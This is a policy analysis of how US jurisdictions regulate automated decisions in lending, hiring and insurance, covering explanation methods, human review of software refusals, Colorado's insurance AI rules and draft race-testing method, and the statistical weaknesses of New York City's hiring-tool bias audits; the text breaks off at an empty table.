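A longer list doesn't solve the problem when factors interact. A model might start everyone at 700 points, subtract 40 for a high card balance, and subtract 70 if the applicant has both changed jobs and moved house within the past year. Either change alone would not lower the score. An applicant with a high balance and both changes would score 590 but need 660.

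| Factor | Points gained if only this factor changes | Share of the 110 lost points under Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High card balance | 40 | 40 |
| New job | 70 | 35 |
| Recent move | 70 | 35 |

Shapley values are a common way to explain a model's output. They average a factor's effect over every order in which one could add the factors, so the new job and the move split their joint penalty equally. A lender using this method would list the card balance first among its reasons for refusal. But if the applicant pays off her card, her score rises only to 630 and the lender refuses her again. If she had kept the balance and stayed in her old job, she would have scored 660 and got the loan.

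Both columns describe the model correctly, but one shows what would have changed the score and the other shows how much each factor contributed to it. Someone deciding what to do next needs the first. The August draft required a firm to describe its principal reasons accurately but didn't specify which method to use, so two firms could use identical models and give the same person different explanations.

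Hiring adds a difficulty because employers compare applicants with each other. In another of the August draft's examples, software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The applicant in eleventh place may have no shortcoming for the employer to report, and would have got an interview if one stronger candidate had not applied. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October 2026, argued that people need to know the grounds for a decision well enough to investigate what may be wrong with it. "Your performance scores and technical assessment", which is close to the draft's model wording for a refused promotion, identifies the data but gives an employee little to investigate.

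### Illinois requires less

Illinois employers have had to give notice of AI use since January 2026, when House Bill 3773 took effect. The duty covers AI used in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and several other employment decisions. Unlike Colorado, Illinois does not require the employer to explain a particular refusal, correct data or offer human review.

The statute left the timing and form of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights, which has postponed its rules, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. So employers must now give notice without official instructions on how to do it. It is also unclear whether they must notify rejected applicants, because the covered uses include recruitment and hiring but the notice clause refers to "an employee".

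Illinois gives workers a stronger remedy than Colorado does. The notice duty is in the Illinois Human Rights Act, so someone who should have received a notice and didn't can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and may later be able to sue. In Colorado, an applicant has to rely on the attorney general to enforce the law.

### Reserving refusals for a clinician

Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer can use software to help review requests for care, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The software must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely solely on group data. The human review happens before any refusal and without the patient asking, whereas a Colorado applicant gets a reviewer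 only if she requests one after the refusal.

A clinician can approve a decision without reviewing the case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that the insurer's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. Software flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. The doctors had the authority and training to disagree with the software, but they could not have read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

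### How often reviewers disagree with the software

Experiments suggest that people follow hiring software closely even when it is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones, but when a simulated AI tool favored a racial group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. The participants were not recruiters making real hires, so the exact figure may not apply to actual hiring.

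From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. The software calculated each person's profile from their interview answers, and the official could change it. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) found in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that officials did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Niklas later said the reasons included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

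A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the software could be right. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than earlier hires. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. The results count against assuming that more human intervention is always better, though length of stay is only one measure of a good hire and the study didn't test whether managers corrected discrimination.

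The number of reversals is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Suppose software wrongly rejects 50 people out of 1,000. A reviewer who reverses five decisions, all correctly, has missed 45 errors. A reviewer who reverses 50 at random looks ten times as independent but would be expected to fix only two or three errors. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful. That is fair for the case in question, but one reversal is weak evidence about the reviewer's other decisions.

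A better check is to give reviewers some files with known errors, because this measures whether they catch mistakes, which is the purpose of requiring human review. An employer could take 100 old applications, plant a serious mistake in 10 of them, such as a missing license or the wrong job history, and count how many the reviewer catches. It could repeat the exercise with less time per file to find out when reviewers start missing too many errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers may be more careful if they know about the exercise.

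Colorado's rules mostly regulate the conditions for a good review. The August draft required a reviewer who had not made the original decision, was not a subordinate of the person who had, and was protected from retaliation. The Chamber complained that the October version went beyond the statute, which it said requires only a trained person with the power to override. The statute requires somewhat more than that, including primary evidence and enough information to understand the output. But the Chamber has a point about small firms. In a business with five employees, nearly everyone reports to the owner who made the decision, and the draft addressed this only by adding "whenever feasible".

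The August draft also let the type of review depend on the complaint, with uneven results. If a tenant's record omits that an investigation cleared her, a reviewer looks at her evidence. If a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card, the reviewer may check only that the software worked properly, and can stop after confirming that her credit score was below the store's cutoff. That is a sensible use of the reviewer's time if the shopper suspects a glitch, but it doesn't help her if she objects that the cutoff is too crude.

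The statute doesn't require firms to publish their reversal rates or send them to the attorney general, and the attorney general's annual enforcement report doesn't have to include them. Unless the attorney general asks for a firm's files, nobody outside the firm will know whether its reviewers ever change a decision.

### Whether people use their rights

The best case for notices is that the data behind these decisions is often wrong, and the person concerned may be the only one who can tell. In a study for Congress published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their credit reports and dispute any mistakes. About a fifth got at least one report corrected. For about 5 percent, the corrections raised a credit score enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. The participants had an expert to guide them, which a rejected job applicant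 will not have.

Without that help, few people contest a refusal. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), by the health policy research organization KFF, covers the private version of the federal insurance program for older people. It found that insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those. Appeals therefore changed the result in just under 10 percent of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817).

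Appeals clearly work for the people who make them. But nearly nine in ten refusals went unchallenged, and many of those may have been wrong too. Nobody can tell how many from the appeals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If appeals would have overturned even a fifth of the unchallenged refusals, that is about 565,000 decisions, compared with the roughly 306,000 that appeals did change.

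Job applicants will probably appeal less often than patients. A patient has a doctor who knows the system and often wants to provide the treatment. An applicant who has sent out 60 applications may get dozens of disclosures, each offering a review that could finish after someone else has started the job. The students found few such notices in New York City, so many applicants have probably never seen one.

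A notice can do some good even if the applicant never reads it. To write an accurate explanation, the employer has to find out what its software does, and some will discover that they can't. The attorney general can also compare the notice with the employer's records, if the office has enough staff to do so.

SB 1120's approach is attractive for severe harms because it protects patients who would never appeal, but it takes a lot of staff time. An employer that rejects 2,000 applicants and spends ten minutes reviewing each one needs more than 330 hours. If it reviews rejections only on request and 3 percent of applicants ask, it needs 10 hours. As a compromise, the employer could review a random sample of all rejections as well as the ones people contest. Sampling 100 files would take about 17 more hours and let the employer estimate how many of its software's rejections are wrong, including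 those nobody contests.

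## Examining insurers' models and governance

An insurance commissioner can ask an insurer which models it uses and then read the files, without waiting for a rejected customer to ask for a review. Local Law 144 gives New York City's consumer department no comparable power over employers.

### Powers that predate AI

A company needs a state license to sell insurance, and the state's insurance commissioner can threaten to revoke it. In many lines of insurance, companies must also file their prices and the calculations behind them. The Colorado Division of Insurance uses filings for several health products to ensure that rates are not "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". Regulators learn less from filings about life insurance, where states mostly leave prices to the companies, or about software that picks which claims to investigate.

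Examinations fill some of that gap. A financial examination checks whether an insurer can pay its claims, and a market conduct examination checks how it treats customers. Regulators also talk to insurers between examinations. DoingItLocal's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Insurance* describes annual meetings where Connecticut's insurance department and insurers discuss the insurers' AI models, including the logic used in pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms).

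In 2021 Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 applied these powers to software. The law, now in the Colorado Revised Statutes as *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), lets the commissioner examine an insurer's use of external consumer data, algorithms and predictive models in anything from marketing to claims, and requires the insurer to cooperate.

### What counts as unfair discrimination

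The statute bans unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability, religion and several other traits. An insurer's use of external consumer data, or of a model that relies on it, is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- The data or model correlates with a protected trait.
- Using it leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group.
- That outcome is worse than the link to the insurer's losses and costs can reasonably justify.

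Suppose customers with several late bill payments cost an insurer 20 percent more in claims, and late payment is more common in one ethnic group than in others. A 20 percent surcharge on late payers raises that group's average premium, but only in line with its claims, so it is probably lawful. A 40 percent surcharge would be hard to defend because it would exceed the extra claims.

The statute doesn't apply to title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial policies. It also doesn't require insurers to test traditional underwriting, such as a life insurer's use of medical history, unless the same model uses external consumer data. An insurer that adds a credit score to a medical model may therefore have to test the medical information too.

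### What Regulation 10-1-1 requires

The legislature left the details to the commissioner, who had to consult insurers and consumer representatives about each type of insurance. The resulting Regulation 10-1-1 has applied to life insurers since November 2023. It addresses only race, although the statute lists eight other traits.

In August 2025 the division extended the regulation to private car insurance and health plans, effective that October, as InsureReinsure reported. These insurers had to file a progress report by December 1, 2025. Since July 1, 2026, they have had to show the division evidence of compliance on request and file a full report every year.

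Suppose a car insurer in Denver buys a risk score that a vendor calculates from customers' credit scores and driving data from a device in the car. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* treats both sources as external consumer data, so the regulation covers the score and any pricing model that uses it.

The insurer's board or a board committee must oversee how the company uses such data and models. Senior managers are accountable for the strategy, and a governance group brings together departments such as legal, underwriting, actuarial and data science. The insurer also needs a written process for deciding which uses carry the most risk for customers.

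Next, the insurer makes an inventory of every external data source and every model that uses one, with its version, purpose and outputs. If the vendor releases a new version of the score, the insurer has to document any material change and the reason for it. It must also monitor whether the model's performance drifts.

The insurer remains responsible for what it buys from vendors. It must document how it selects and oversees them and produce any vendor documents the division needs. A vendor can send these directly to the division to avoid showing the insurer how its score works. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has proposed that vendors of data and models register with regulators. Silverstein (2026) reported in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* that industry comments might narrow the plan, and Alston & Bird noted that registration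 would not relieve insurers of their duties.

The rules cover customers in less detail than governance. The insurer must have a process for complaints and give people the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. When a health plan uses these tools to help decide whether to deny or change requested care, a clinician acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for the decision.

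The annual report can't exceed ten pages, including an executive summary, and must address 13 requirements, so each one gets less than a page. It lists the job title and qualifications of everyone responsible for a requirement. An officer must sign it to attest that the insurer complies, and an insurer that can't attest must submit a corrective plan. The division can request the underlying files, and the report mainly helps it decide which ones to request.

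Insurers that use no external consumer data must still file a statement each year, signed by an officer, that they use neither such data nor models that rely on it. This requirement largely solves the problem of null compliance for the regulator, because a missing filing is itself a violation. It doesn't help outsiders, since the filings are confidential.

### Reporting on tests the state had not prescribed

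The 2023 regulation required life insurers to document their tests for unfair discrimination but didn't specify which tests to run. The division planned to specify them in a separate rule and released a draft on September 28, 2023, with the first results due on April 1, 2024. It didn't adopt the rule in time, and life insurers then asked what they should write about testing in the reports due that December.

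The division answered with a bulletin in October 2024 and reissued it a year later. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing quantitative tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but said the division would expect a description after that. When the division reissued the bulletin again on June 10, 2026, more than two and a half years after publishing its draft, Colorado still had no testing rule. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers car and health insurers too and lasts until the division adopts testing rules for each type of insurance.

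The 2025 amendment may have made the gap worse. The original regulation required a framework to remedy unfair discrimination "if detected". The amended text refers to discrimination that an insurer detects through testing requirements the division has established, and the division has established none. On a literal reading, an insurer that found a disparity with its own test would have no duty under the regulation to correct it. The commissioner would have to rely directly on the statute, which still bans unfair discrimination.

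The Denver car insurer can therefore have an active board committee, an accurate inventory and a signed report without telling the division whether Black customers pay more than white customers with similar driving records.

### How the draft test worked

Insurers mostly don't ask applicants their race, and the statute doesn't require them to. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require life insurers to estimate race using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share an applicant's surname, then adjusts it for how common the applicant's first name and neighborhood are in each racial group.

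In an invented case with only two groups, 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40 percent are Black. Among white people, 2 in 1,000 have her first name and 1 in 10,000 live in her neighborhood. Among Black people, 3 in 1,000 have her first name and 3 in 10,000 live in her neighborhood. The relative weights are 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 for white and 0.4 × 3 × 3 = 3.6 for Black, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 3.6/(1.2 + 3.6), or 75 percent.

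The insurer would then go through these steps each year:

1. Compare approval rates for Hispanic, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. Compare premiums per $1,000 of coverage in the same way. The calculation could allow for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use.
2. Stop if the difference isn't statistically significant, which the draft defined as a p-value below 0.05.
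3. Stop if the difference is small. For approvals, the threshold was five percentage points. For premiums, it was a rate 5 percent above the average for all policies.
4. Otherwise, look for the cause. The insurer would model its decisions twice, once with estimated race and once without, and compare the weight on each external variable in the two models.
5. If a variable's weight differed, treat that variable and any model using it as unfairly discriminatory, take immediate steps to fix the problem and test whether the fix worked.

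If the average policy costs $2 a year per $1,000 of coverage, the premium threshold is $2.10. On a $500,000 policy, that is $1,050 a year instead of $1,000. The approval threshold is fairly strict. If one group's approval rate were 90 percent and another's were 85 percent, the gap would trigger further testing, even though the impact ratio would be 0.94, well above the 0.8 minimum under the four-fifths rule.

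Step 4 tests for variables that stand in for race. If a credit score's large apparent effect shrinks a lot when race is added to the model, some of that effect came from the score's correlation with race.

But the draft allowed no tolerance in this comparison. Adding a variable to a statistical model almost always shifts the other weights slightly, so nearly every external variable that reached step 4 would have failed. Insurers would have had to remove or alter data because of differences too small to matter. A workable rule needs to set a minimum size below which a change doesn't count as a failure.

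By contrast, the first steps could miss real disparities at small companies. If an insurer approves 180 of 200 white applicants and 41 of 50 Black applicants, the gap is eight percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so the insurer could stop at step 2. The draft reduced this problem a little by adding each year's applications to those from earlier years.

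### Insurers' objections

In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, presented its own version of a testing rule, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The group was evidently willing to discuss some form of testing, and the disputes are about how to measure race, what justifies a difference and who sees the results.

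Estimates of race based on names and addresses are often wrong for individuals, so an insurer might not want a rule to depend on them. The usual reply is that the test only needs to be right about groups, and that random errors hide disparities more often than they create them. Suppose an insurer approves 90 percent of white applicants and 83 percent of Black applicants. Of the applicants it classifies as Black, 25 percent are actually white, and of those it classifies as white, 5 percent are actually Black. The measured approval rates are then 89.65 percent for white applicants and 84.75 percent for Black applicants. The measured gap is 4.9 points instead of the true seven, which is too small to require the insurer to investigate.

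But the errors might not be random. The method is more likely to misclassify Black applicants who live in mostly white neighborhoods. If those applicants also have higher incomes and better approval rates, leaving them out makes the gap look larger than it is. An insurer could check for this by asking a sample of customers to volunteer their race and comparing their answers with the estimates.

Insurers charge different prices because customers have different risks, so a difference between groups doesn't by itself show that a price is unfair. The statute's third condition allows for this, but the draft test left that condition out. Steps 4 and 5 examined how a variable affected the insurer's decisions without using data on deaths or claims, so they couldn't distinguish a surcharge that matched costs from one that was twice as high.

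This is the best objection to the draft, but it justifies adding a step to the testing rather than abandoning it. The insurer has the claims data and could show how much of the difference those data account for. The insurer should also have to explain why a less harmful variable wouldn't predict claims about as well.

New York has a similar process. Its Department of Financial Services, which will also oversee frontier developers, released a proposal for comment, as JD Supra noted, and issued the final circular letter on underwriting and pricing in July 2024. Under the circular, an insurer should check whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need. New York didn't prescribe a single statistical test or threshold,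 so insurers have more room for judgment than under Colorado's draft, and their results will be harder to compare.

An insurer's inventory and test results contain trade secrets that competitors would like to have. Colorado's statute addresses this concern almost completely by making the documents the division holds confidential, exempt from open-records laws and subpoenas, and inadmissible in private lawsuits. The commissioner can still use them in the state's own cases.

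This protection gives insurers much less reason to avoid testing than New York City employers, who must publish their audits. But it also keeps the evidence from customers who may have a good claim and prevents outside researchers from checking whether the division interprets it correctly. Keeping results private still seems worthwhile for a first round of tests, because honest results that only the regulator sees are more useful than no results.

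### The national bulletin and questionnaire

Most states that have acted on insurers' AI have taken a less demanding approach, adopting a model bulletin that the NAIC approved in December 2023. The bulletin sets out how insurers should govern AI under laws that already apply to them. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it (Mills 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*).

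In Connecticut, for example, the unfair insurance practices act provides part of the legal basis, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC-25*. The bulletin also tells insurers what documents the department may request in an examination (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). Connecticut added a yearly certification that the NAIC's version doesn't require (Day Pitney, 2024). The Casualty Actuarial Society described Colorado's approach as more prescriptive, particularly because it focuses on testing for racial discrimination, but noted that the detailed testing guidance was still pending.

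The NAIC wrote a set of questionnaires for examiners because a bulletin doesn't specify what they should ask. The set was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Connecticut and Florida, began testing it in March 2026. According to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), some states used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers as a separate inquiry.

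| Exhibit | What the insurer reports |
| --- | --- |
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and what they are for |
| B | How the company governs, tests and oversees them, including those from vendors |
| C | Details of high-risk models |
| D | The data the models use |

A regulator can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer makes little use of AI. This saves effort, but the answers depend partly on the insurer's own judgment, because the regulator may let it decide which models are financially material and may rely on the insurer's risk ratings. The August draft requires the insurer to disclose and explain its materiality threshold, so an examiner can at least challenge it.

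Before the pilot started, trade groups complained in a letter, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no defined duration and could apparently lead to penalties. They wanted participation to be voluntary, which would have made the pilot less informative because the insurers with the worst records would have been the least likely to join. The complaint about penalties is more reasonable, since a company that fears punishment for a candid answer to a trial question will give a vague one. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* reported that the states would use their examination authority to keep answers confidential, but that doesn't settle whether the states could act on those answers.

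The NAIC has described how the pilot changed the questionnaire, but not what regulators learned about insurers from it. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary lists the main changes. Regulators now explicitly request an inventory of models, which Colorado has required of life insurers since 2023. They also have new questions about how a company explains its models' decisions and oversees third-party models. The working group planned to have a final version ready for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting.

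Regulators mainly want to "get smart about how insurers are using AI", Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer at Faegre Drinker, said in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*. The modest results fit that aim. Decades-old examination powers gave regulators access to the companies, but regulators still had to work out what to ask.

### Whether the paperwork reflects practice

In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group that two companies can have the same AI policy but govern their systems very differently. He said the answer he heard most consistently was that a human is in the loop, but that he had seen little documentation of it.

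He suggested asking for evidence of specific events. An insurer should be able to show a case in which a reviewer changed a result or monitoring led it to restrict a model. A dashboard that never leads to change is weak evidence. An examiner could apply this to the Denver car insurer by picking one update to the vendor's score and asking who noticed it, what tests they ran and whether anyone could have rejected it.

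Imsirovic also described how a model inventory that records only version numbers can fail to show changes in what a model can do. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave frontier models ten times as much computing budget on simulated cyberattacks, their performance rose by 59 percent without retraining. An insurer could likewise give a model new tools or permission to pay claims without changing its version.

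*Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on December 4 that the state's proposal would also require mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions.

Colorado's insurance division doesn't appear to have announced any penalty, completed examination or withdrawn model under Regulation 10-1-1, though it can fine a company, order it to stop a practice, or suspend its license. The lack of announcements is hard to interpret because an insurer could drop a discriminatory variable after a private conversation with the division, without the public knowing. Until July 2025, the statute required a yearly report to legislators that covered any resulting changes in insurance rates.

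The commissioner can still publish aggregated data without naming companies. The division could report how many insurers use external consumer data, how many could not attest to compliance and how many changed a model after an examination. These counts would reveal no trade secrets and would let legislators see whether the governance rules are changing any models while the testing rule remains unwritten.

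## Testing a tool for discrimination

Colorado has not yet told insurers how to test their models, but New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. The city defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Its rules specify what the auditor must calculate but leave employers and auditors a lot of freedom in choosing the data.

### How a bias audit is done

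Under New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, an audit has five steps:

1. The auditor obtains data on people the tool has assessed, usually real applicants.
2. The auditor groups them by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and separately counts anyone whose sex or race is unknown.
3. The auditor calculates a rate for each group. If the tool decides who moves forward, this is the selection rate, the share of the group that the tool selects. If the tool gives scores, it is the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.
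4. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.
5. The employer publishes a summary with the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group, the number of people in no known group, the source of the data, and the date it started using the tool.

In an example from *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men (0.5/0.5) and 0.8 for women (0.4/0.5), which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the tool advanced only 39 women, their ratio would be 0.78 and would fail the rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it treats the two results alike.

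An impact ratio doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one sex and 40% of the other, a ratio of 0.8. If the tool's underlying selection rate were the same for both, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six with 100 men and 100 women, but less than one time in 100,000 with 1,000 of each. The city has set no standard for statistical significance, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of answers to common questions.

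Small groups make this worse. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The highest scoring rate, meaning the share of a group that scores above the median, is 75 percent. Two groups have that rate, with 12 of 16 Hispanic men and 3 of 4 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men above the median. Ten of the 20 Black men scored above it, exactly the average rate for all applicants, but their impact ratio is only 0.67 because the auditor has to compare them with the group with the highest rate. Ten of the 14 groups that combine sex and race have ratios below 0.8, and chance could explain many of these low ratios.

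An auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but must give a reason and still publish the group's size and rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the auditing company Eticas.ai, want the city to drop this exception. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they point out that Native American and Pacific Islander residents each make up far less than 2 percent of the city's population, so auditors can routinely leave out their ratios.

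They are right about who loses protection, but a ratio for a very small group is nearly meaningless. In the city's other worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Combining several years of data for these groups would protect them better than publishing a ratio that one person can change so much.

### What the published audits contained

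Gerchick and her coauthors, from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, tried to find every bias audit published between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so they searched employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites and search engines, and compared their list with those of other researchers. One audit on an auditor's website sometimes led them to several more.

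After hundreds of hours, the researchers had 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They probably missed some. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers saved a proper copy.

| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
| --- | --- |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
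| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date when the employer began using the tool | 86% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |

*Source: Gerchick and colleagues*

The 53 percent figure doesn't mean that half of these tools discriminate illegally, because the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and some of the groups were tiny. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

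A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the auditor is supposed to divide each group's rate by the highest rate. Most of the ratios above 1 were in DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools from HireVue, a hiring software vendor. Because of how DCI combined data, the comparison group sometimes didn't have the highest rate. So auditors applied even the simple part of the test differently.

The 53 percent can also be reconciled with *Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues, which found that 96 percent of 386 impact ratios from 13 audit reports were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. An audit with 24 ratios above 0.8 and one below would count as having a low ratio, even though 96 percent of its ratios are above 0.8.

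A full audit like the city's examples has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations). If each had an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, about 61 percent of audits (1 − 0.96²³) would have at least one ratio below 0.8. Real ratios aren't independent, and the two studies covered different sets of audits, but the calculation shows that both figures can easily be true. The 96 percent figure is the more misleading one if readers take it to mean that 96 percent of tools had no low ratios.

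### Where the numbers came from

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of how employers had used the tool. Another 16 percent used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell what the remaining 9 percent used.

Some of the test data was useless for detecting discrimination. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a standard random-number function instead of the hiring tool. If every group's scores are drawn at random from the same range, the impact ratios will be close to 1 in a large sample, whatever the real tool does. Another audit's test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

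The city allows test data only when there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has set no requirements for test data. The audit summary has to explain why the auditor used test data and how they obtained it. An auditor might therefore comply with the rules by generating random scores and describing the method honestly.

Historical data can mislead too, because it may come from many employers. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) lets an employer rely on an audit of pooled data if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers in the pool don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, and they may use different cutoff scores.

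Suppose a large retailer and a small law firm use the same tool. The retailer has 900 male and 900 female applicants and selects half of each. The firm sets a much higher cutoff and selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. In the pooled data, the selection rate is 50 percent for men and 47 percent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.94. The law firm's own ratio is 0.4, but it can publish the pooled ratio and comply with the law.

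Pooling has a legitimate purpose, because a small employer may learn very little from its own data. But Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit. The city could keep the benefit of pooling while requiring each employer to publish its own figures next to the pooled ones.

They also found results that appeared more than once without explanation, which they called silent duplicates. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling could innocently explain this. But someone who compares these employers may be reading the same evidence several times, and the 116 audits contain less independent evidence than 116 separate analyses would.

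A new audit may not contain new evidence either. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. The department sets no limit on the age of the data. The racial makeup in some audits led Galdon Clavell and González Sendino to suspect that the applicants weren't from New York City, and they recommended that auditors use only the past 12 months of data from hiring relevant to the city.

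### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves those applicants out of the ratios. In several audits, far more people were left out than counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change the ratios.

Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to the group, its selection rate is *s*/(*n* + *x*) if the tool rejected them all and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*) if it selected them all. The true rate lies between the two. Dividing both by the top group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

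For example, if 80 of a group's 200 known applicants are selected and the top group's selection rate is 0.5, the published impact ratio is (80/200)/0.5 = 0.8. If another 100 applicants have no recorded group, the true ratio could be as low as (80/300)/0.5, or about 0.53, if all of them belong to this group and none were selected. It could be as high as (180/300)/0.5 = 1.2 if all of them belong to it and all were selected. The published 0.8 is therefore compatible with a severe disparity against the group or with the group having the highest selection rate.

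Across the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 by this method. The researchers acknowledged that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group and presented the ranges only as a demonstration. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

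In the example, if the group makes up half of the known applicants, the milder assumption gives it 50 of the 100 unknown ones. The range then narrows, running from (80/250)/0.5 = 0.64 to (130/250)/0.5 = 1.04. This assumption may be too mild, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race. The researchers' review of earlier work also suggested that the assumption was unlikely to hold.

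Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer knows how many of the applicants of unknown race the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing that figure. Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100. In the worst case for the group, the 55 rejected applicants all belong to it and the 45 selected ones don't, so the ratio is (80/255)/0.5, or about 0.63. In the best case, the reverse is true and the ratio is (125/245)/0.5, or about 1.02. Both calculations hold the top group's rate at 0.5, as the researchers did. The range is still wide, but publishing the figure rules out the most extreme possibilities and takes almost no extra work.

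Another option would be to estimate people's race from their names and addresses. Colorado's draft test for life insurers would require this, but New York City forbids estimates in a bias audit. The ban prevents errors from wrong estimates, but it also leaves many people out of the audit. A better rule might allow estimates as a supplement if the auditor reported them separately.

### A cutoff at the median

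For tools that give scores, the audit compares how many people in each group score above the median. Few employers use the median as their cutoff. An employer with 500 applicants and ten interview slots, for example, would interview only the top 2 percent.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that a single cutoff can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a tool gives these scores to ten applicants in each of two groups:

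- Group A: 10, 20, 30, 40, 45, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95
- Group B: 42, 44, 46, 47, 48, 52, 54, 56, 58, 75

The median of all 20 scores is 50, and five people in each group score above it, so the audit's impact ratio is 1 for both groups. But the applicants' outcomes depend on the employer's cutoff.

| Employer interviews everyone scoring | Group A | Group B | Lowest impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
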